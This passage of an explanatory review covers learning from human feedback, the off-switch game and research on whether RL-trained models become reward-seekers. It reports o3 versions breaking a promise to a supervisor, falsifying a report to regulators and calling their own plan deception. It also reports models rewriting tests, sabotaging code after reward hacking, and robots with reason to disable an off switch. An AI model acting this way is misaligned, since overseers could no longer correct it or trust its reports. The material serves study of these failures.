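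They then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had walked across colored tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants were just trying to score well, while others knew that a learner would watch them. The robot that expected teaching did worse with both groups, although the difference wasn't significant for the people who were trying to teach.

Part of the reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, which would still have left it ahead. So the real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways that the researchers hadn't identified.

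Giving the robot a mixed model, which predicted the teachers' behavior much better, didn't improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan show that a better predictor can even be worse for inferring goals. In their example, the learner assumes that two goals are equally common, although one accounts for six of the nine cases. The worse predictor has an error that happens to offset this mistake. A designer who tests human models only on how well they predict actions could therefore choose one that is worse for inferring goals.

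### People who are still finding out what they want

All of these models assume that the person knows their own goal. But someone rearranging a desk may be trying out layouts to see which they like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this with a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a player has to find the best of several machines by trying them. In each round, the person tells the robot which machine they would like to play, and the robot decides which one to play. Only the person sees the payout.

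Helping someone who already knows the best machine is easy, even if they sometimes ask for the wrong one. The robot can play the machine they have requested most often, and it will make only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasts.

The same rule can fail with someone who is still learning. Suppose a person has a reliable café and tries a new one, which is better on average but serves them a bad meal that day. They go back to asking for the old one. The robot counts the requests, concludes that they prefer the old café, and orders from it forever. The person might have kept choosing the old café without the robot too, but a robot that knew they were still learning could have tried the new one again.

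Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated people with four machines over 50 rounds. Each machine paid 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total payout.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person knows the best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the machine with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
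| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each machine as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors machines that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Explores almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that the person already knew what they wanted was worse than giving no help in four of the five cases. (Even the correct model did slight harm to the near-perfect explorer, who had little to gain, because the training method was only approximate.)

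People who learn well by themselves aren't necessarily the easiest to help. A person who stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss does badly alone, because they abandon good machines after any bad result. But their next request always shows the robot whether the last round paid, so the robot can learn almost as if it had seen the payouts.

A robot's model can be right that the person is learning but wrong about how they learn. A robot trained to help near-perfect explorers reduced the payouts of five of the six kinds of person in the tests, including one who already knew the best machine. A robot trained on the first kind in the table helped all four weaker learners. Some wrong models are therefore much safer than others, but the people in these tests were short computer programs, so the experiment doesn't show which model would be safest with real people.

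### The off switch

If a robot's model of a person may be wrong, the person needs to be able to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) offers a reason why a robot that is uncertain about the person's goal might allow this. In the game, the robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, and it has an action available that may be good or bad for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the uncertainty as a random draw of the action's value, where the person knows the result and the robot knows only the probabilities.

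Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot waits, a person who never makes mistakes will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to obey.

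Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. If p is the robot's probability that the action is good, the same calculation shows that waiting beats acting when

e < 1 − p

The robot should wait only if it expects the person to be wrong less often than it would be. The table uses an error rate of 10%.

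| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 |

As the robot becomes more certain, it has less reason to wait for the person. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, even if the person never makes mistakes, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. This does little harm if its certainty is justified, since the person would have had little reason to stop it. But a robot with a wrong model of the human can be both certain and mistaken, which makes disabling the switch dangerous.

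For example, suppose that misread feedback, like the peanut purchase, has made the robot 99% sure of an action that is good only 60% of the time. The robot will act at once because it expects 9.8, but it will get 2 on average, when waiting would have given 5. The misread feedback has misled the robot about the goal and also removed its reason to let the person correct it.

The robot can also be wrong about the person's reliability. If it believes the person errs half the time, it values waiting at 6 − 5 = 1, so it acts at once, which is worth 2. If the person really errs only 5% of the time, waiting would have been worth 5.5.

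A harder case arises when the robot's list of possible goals leaves something out. The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner might think of clean floors, noise and electricity, but not of a baby asleep in the next room. Suppose the robot should carry on cleaning under every goal it considers. When the parent presses stop, the press is a mistake under all of those goals, and equally likely under each. By Bayes' rule, the robot's beliefs don't change, and ten more presses won't change them either. In a related result, Hadfield-Menell proves that a robot that takes orders can keep choosing worse actions, however many orders it sees, if its model leaves out something the person cares about.

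These examples show that relying on the off-switch argument offers the least protection when the designer has made a serious mistake, which is when people would most need the switch. They don't refute the argument, which assumes a reasonably rational person and a robot that is uncertain about what that person wants. But a designer who wants a switch that works regardless of the robot's beliefs has to build it some other way.

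### Planning for a wrong model

One response is to have the learner infer the person's biases along with their goals. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve a human model: designers can add known biases by hand, or a learner can estimate the model from data. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, combine the two. Their assistant starts with a range of possible goals and biases and updates its estimates of both as it observes someone working.

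In one model, a person first thinks of an action. The assistant then suggests another, and the person's probability of switching depends on how much better the suggestion seems to them. A person who rejects a good suggestion may want something else or may have misunderstood the problem, so the assistant considers both possibilities and looks for advice the person would find useful. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, an assistant that inferred the person's biases did better than one that ignored them.

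This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because De Peuter and Kaski choose the range of biases in advance, and that range excludes a perfectly perverse person. Other evidence can sometimes replace such an assumption. For example, the learner that estimated each trainer's consistency could identify a contrary trainer because it also had the game's own reward.

De Peuter and Kaski's assistant only gives advice, so the person can reject a bad suggestion. This limits the harm from a wrong model, whatever the assistant believes. A version that could also act by itself earned more reward but gave the person less of this protection.

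Designers can also use broad priors, which give some probability to many goals and many kinds of person. In the off-switch game, a robot that always assigned at least a 15% probability to being wrong would defer to anyone it expected to err less often than that. Broad priors slow learning and lead to more interruptions. If the prior treats every goal and every planner as equally plausible, the robot learns nothing about what the person wants. Even a broad prior can't help with something it leaves out, such as a sleeping baby.

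The best reply to the objection is that the other readings also contain models of the human, often cruder ones. A learner that maximizes praise assumes that the trainer never gives net positive feedback for a loop of actions it could repeat. TAMER assumes one fixed rating for each action in each situation, Advise assumes that a teacher's errors are independent, and the usual reward model for a chatbot assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Designers who avoid Bayes' rule still make assumptions about people, but they may not write them down, which makes them harder to test.

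However, a cruder model isn't always more dangerous. The robot that expected ordinary walking modeled teachers less accurately than the one that expected teaching, but it was safer. The readings also fail in different ways. A dog that takes labels as advice copies its owner's mistakes, but it accepts a clear and repeated "wrong". A dog that infers goals can dismiss that label as a mistake, so if its model of the owner is inaccurate, it may ignore an owner who is right.

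## Whether a trained model comes to pursue the feedback itself

Choosing how a learner interprets feedback does not determine what the trained model will pursue. Some learners are designed to pursue feedback, such as VI-TAMER, which predicts the trainer's reward for each move and plans to collect as much of it as possible. Language models have no such planner built in. RLHF adjusts billions of parameters until high-scoring replies become likely, and many different mechanisms inside the network could produce those replies.

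Suppose an owner has used biscuits to train a dog to walk straight into the house every time. The table shows four things the dog may have learned and how each would affect its behavior if circumstances changed.

| What the dog pursues | A visitor hands out biscuits by the pond | The owner now wants it in the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Biscuits | Goes to the pond | Goes wherever it expects a biscuit |
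| Being indoors | Goes indoors | Goes indoors |
| Whatever the owner wants | Goes indoors | Goes to the garden |
| Nothing, it steps forward out of habit | Steps forward | Steps forward |

The dog that pursues biscuits is reward-seeking, which means it chooses actions because it believes they will score highly. All four dogs behave identically during the original lessons, so the owner has no basis for giving them different feedback.

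### Turner's argument

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against assuming that training on reward produces a model that wants reward. The argument starts from what reward does during training. In a simple policy-gradient method, after action a in state s earns reward r, the network's adjustable numbers, θ, change by

Δθ = α × r × ∇log π(a | s)

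This is the COACH update with reward in place of the trainer's signal, since ∇log π = ∇π / π. Reward changes the network without having to be one of its inputs. The update strengthens whatever inside the network led to the action. If the dog went indoors because it likes a warm floor, the biscuit strengthens its liking for warm floors, whether or not it thinks about biscuits.

On this view, a model doesn't learn to tamper with its reward signal just because doing so would bring more reward. If it never tried tampering during training, no update made that behavior more likely. A capable model could understand that tampering would bring enormous reward and still have no inclination to do it, much as a person can know that a drug would be intensely pleasant and leave it alone. Turner doesn't rule out that a model could come to care about reward, but says this would need a separate explanation.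 The argument is close to shard theory, which compares AI training with what people learn during their lives and which Quintin Pope discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023).

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues agree in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. They cite the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. It had acquired neither the designers' goal nor a desire for reward, since running past a coin earns nothing.

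But that agent had no information about how engineers had trained it. A large language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, unit tests and graders (the automated processes that score a model's output), so it already has the concepts it would need to pursue a score. Designers could also fix the coin problem easily by putting the coin in different places during training. Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training may not remove reward-seeking. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks on every new task, so training doesn't penalize it.

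### A strategy that works everywhere

The opposing argument is that varied training could favor reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards and then doing it helps in almost any task that has a grader, while a habit such as running to the right helps in one game.

A simple calculation shows how the number of training environments could matter. Suppose a learner picks among three strategies in proportion to their weights. An aimless strategy keeps a weight of 1 throughout. A local habit, useful in only one environment, starts at 0.1, and checking what the grader rewards starts at one in a million. Training multiplies the grader strategy's weight by 1.2 in every round, but multiplies the local habit's weight by 1.2 only in rounds in its own environment. The learner gets 100 rounds, divided equally among the environments.

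| Environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of each local habit | Final weight of checking the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.3 million | 83 |
| 2 | 50 | 910 | 83 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.8 | 83 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.62 | 83 |

In a single environment, the learner almost always uses the local habit. With five environments and the same amount of training, it checks the grader about 94% of the time, up from about once in a million attempts at the start.

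The blog post *Physics of RL* studies this competition with a more careful toy model. In that model too, more varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly straight on a log-log plot.

The calculation assumes that practice in one environment transfers fully to the others, and that checking the grader helps as much as the local habit does. It also gives the same advantage to any other general strategy. One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic probably generalizes across environments too, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it scores as well as reward-seeking as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. A variety of environments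 therefore doesn't favor either strategy by itself. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when the grader makes mistakes that a model can predict.

Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) offers an account that both sides can accept. In this account, training favors a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes behavior that gets it selected, but the result also depends on how likely the pattern was before training. This resembles updating a prior belief with Bayes' rule. The two sides would then disagree about quantities, such as how often a model thinks about its grader before training and how much thinking about the grader improves its score.

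Reward may also be too narrow a description of what such a model would want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other, similar motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model might care about having its behavior reinforced but not about its score on the current task. If engineers announced that they would discard today's results, that model would lose its reason to seek a high score, while a model that cared about the score itself would still pursue one.

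### How a trait spreads

To settle such disagreements, researchers need to measure the pressures that training exerts. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They present it as a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and checked it on several training methods and models. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

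*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the question with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change under selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and w measures how much training multiplies that attempt. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with the trait tend to have a higher w.

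Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts at a coding task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the rest succeed 50% of the time, averaging 52%. If training replaces the attempts with copies of the successful ones, w is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.016, so the equation predicts that the share of attempts in which the model thinks about its grader will rise by 0.016 / 0.52, or about 3 percentage points. Counting the successes gives the same result, because those attempts make up 0.12 / 0.52, or 23%, of all successes. If nothing else changed, ten such rounds would bring the share to 61% and twenty to 91%.

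The equation doesn't require that thinking about the grader causes the success. Perhaps the model thinks about its grader mainly when it is already being careful, and the care causes the success. *Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates that a trait can spread this way, using a policy small enough to store as a table of probabilities. The reward depended only on the quality of each action. The researchers added a trait that did not affect the reward, and varied how closely it correlated with quality. The trait became more common when it went with high quality and rarer when it went with low quality. So a model mentioning its grader more often as training goes on is, by itself, weak evidence that mentioning the grader earns reward.

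A trait can't spread if it appears in none of the model's attempts, which supports Turner's point about strategies a model has never tried. What a model does before reinforcement learning therefore matters a great deal. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviors learned in pretraining. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, in which traits that are common at the start have a lasting advantage. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that if several motivations would earn the same reward, designers may be able to influence which of them a model tries without making it worse at its tasks.

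### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for reward-seeking in a real training run. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They then changed what each version believed about its grader and measured how its behavior changed.

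For each comparison, they proceeded in four steps:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model expanded the description into about 4,600 documents for each authority, including memos, news articles and textbooks.
3. They trained one copy of o3 on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
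4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The documents described what each authority preferred but not how AI systems behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Putting the same information in the prompt would have been simpler, but models tend to recognize that as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Giving a model conflicting beliefs about two authorities also helped show which one it was trying to please. In early trials, the researchers gave a model a belief about only one authority at a time. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was then taught that European law favored a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model that wants to serve its users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes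 users share it. It has no such reason if it believes that users want the opposite.

The first tests used harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The researchers trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3 and tested them on 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, leadership and European law. Preferences in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short programming problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but uncertain on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely.

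The most striking result came from a task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise after training on the documents.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
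|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the preferences roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's by nearly 70. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents in which the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behavior. The large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

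Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to rewrite the tests instead of solving the problems. In a choice between two ways of writing a list in code, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

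### From behavior to goals

These results are good evidence that o3's behavior came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader, but weaker evidence about its goals. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by that dependence, so their definition covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that satisfies graders to protect some other goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. These two models could behave very differently when nobody is grading them.

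A third possibility is that the model still treats the grader as evidence about intent. A company's leadership can say it values honesty while building a grader that rewards something else, and a model might reasonably take the grader as the better guide to what the company really wants. The invented documents describe a conflict between the leadership's preferences and the grader's, but they can't rule out that the model doubts the leadership's stated preferences. In one transcript, though, the late version recalled that the leadership would count any lie as a failure, reasoned that it would lose the grader's approval if it failed the tests, and described its own plan as deception. This is hard to reconcile with an attempt to serve the leadership. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

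A model may also follow its grader because it fails to recall what the leadership wants. In another transcript, the model recalled the grader's preference for single quotation marks but not the leadership's preference for double ones. A model that thinks of its grader more readily will follow the grader more often, even if it would have sided with the leadership after remembering both. The researchers considered several such explanations for the trend, including longer reasoning and better absorption of the documents, but found none of them adequate. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways, which the researchers did not check broadly.

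The trend comes from a single training run. In a first attempt to find it elsewhere, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have encouraged reward-seeking less. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean the method needs adjusting. Future models may also learn to distrust beliefs instilled by this kind of training.

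Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, as summarized by Højmark and colleagues, the model represents easily exploited tasks differently from those that are hard to exploit, and the difference grows during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation helps produce the high scores. This is more than Turner assumes, but a model can use information about its grader without having the grader's approval as its final aim.

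### Telling a model that exploits are allowed

If reward shapes whatever led to an action, rewarding the same action could have different effects depending on why the model took it. Work on inoculation prompting in 2025 gives some support to this idea.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code. The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that presented the cheats as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the misbehavior elsewhere largely disappeared.

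The grader paid for the same exploits in both cases, so the amount of reward can't explain the difference. One explanation is that the prompt changed what the exploit implied about the model. Take two characters the model could have, one that follows instructions and one that cheats whenever cheating pays, with the cheat starting at 10%. Suppose the cheat exploits a flawed test 90% of the time whatever the prompt, while the instruction-follower does so 5% of the time if exploits are forbidden and 90% of the time if they are allowed. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

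| Prompt during training | Probability of the cheating character after one exploit |
|---|---|
| Exploits are forbidden | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) = 67% |
| Exploits are allowed | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81) = 10% |

Training may have a similar effect to this calculation, without literally running it, if reinforcing an exploit also reinforces the character most likely to have produced it. Rewarding an allowed shortcut would then teach the model something different from rewarding a forbidden one. Højmark and colleagues say the prompt helps by narrowing the gap between what the designers intend and what the grader rewards, so the model has less reason to learn that the two conflict.

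A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve characters or intentions, is that the prompt makes the model change less during training, so training has less effect on its behavior in other situations. Under the policy-gradient rule, when a model choosing between two actions is rewarded for one it took with probability p, it changes by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If the prompt raises the probability of an exploit from 5% to 90%, the first update after a rewarded exploit shrinks from 0.95 to 0.10 of its maximum.

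Two 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, report results that fit this account. In one, Tan and colleagues trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with an instruction saying that it always speaks Spanish. When the instruction was removed after training, the model used capitals but answered in English. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, which reduced the pressure to change the model in general. Speaking Spanish isn't morally wrong, so the effect doesn't depend on the model seeing its own behavior as bad. In the other paper, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts worked better if they drew out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training, which is what one would expect if surprise matters.

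Both explanations could be partly right. A prompt that made exploits as likely as a permissive prompt does, but called them dishonest, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If only surprise matters, this prompt should protect the model as well as the permissive one. If the apparent meaning of the reward matters, the model should generalize worse than it does with the permissive prompt.

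The model may also still learn the bad behavior but tie it to the training prompt, in which case inoculation would limit where the behavior appears without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies can hide misbehavior until something in the context triggers it. A model that behaves well in ordinary tests might then misbehave when a prompt resembles the one from its training.

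Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* goes further than permission, proposing that developers who can't prevent flawed rewards prepare a harmless motive for those rewards to strengthen. The model would learn to exploit a bad test out of a contained wish to score well, in the hope that training would not strengthen more dangerous motives, such as a long-term desire for power. The proposal is tentative, and under it developers would deliberately allow some reward-seeking. It depends on their being able to influence which motive a reward strengthens, and inoculation prompting is so far only indirect evidence that they can.
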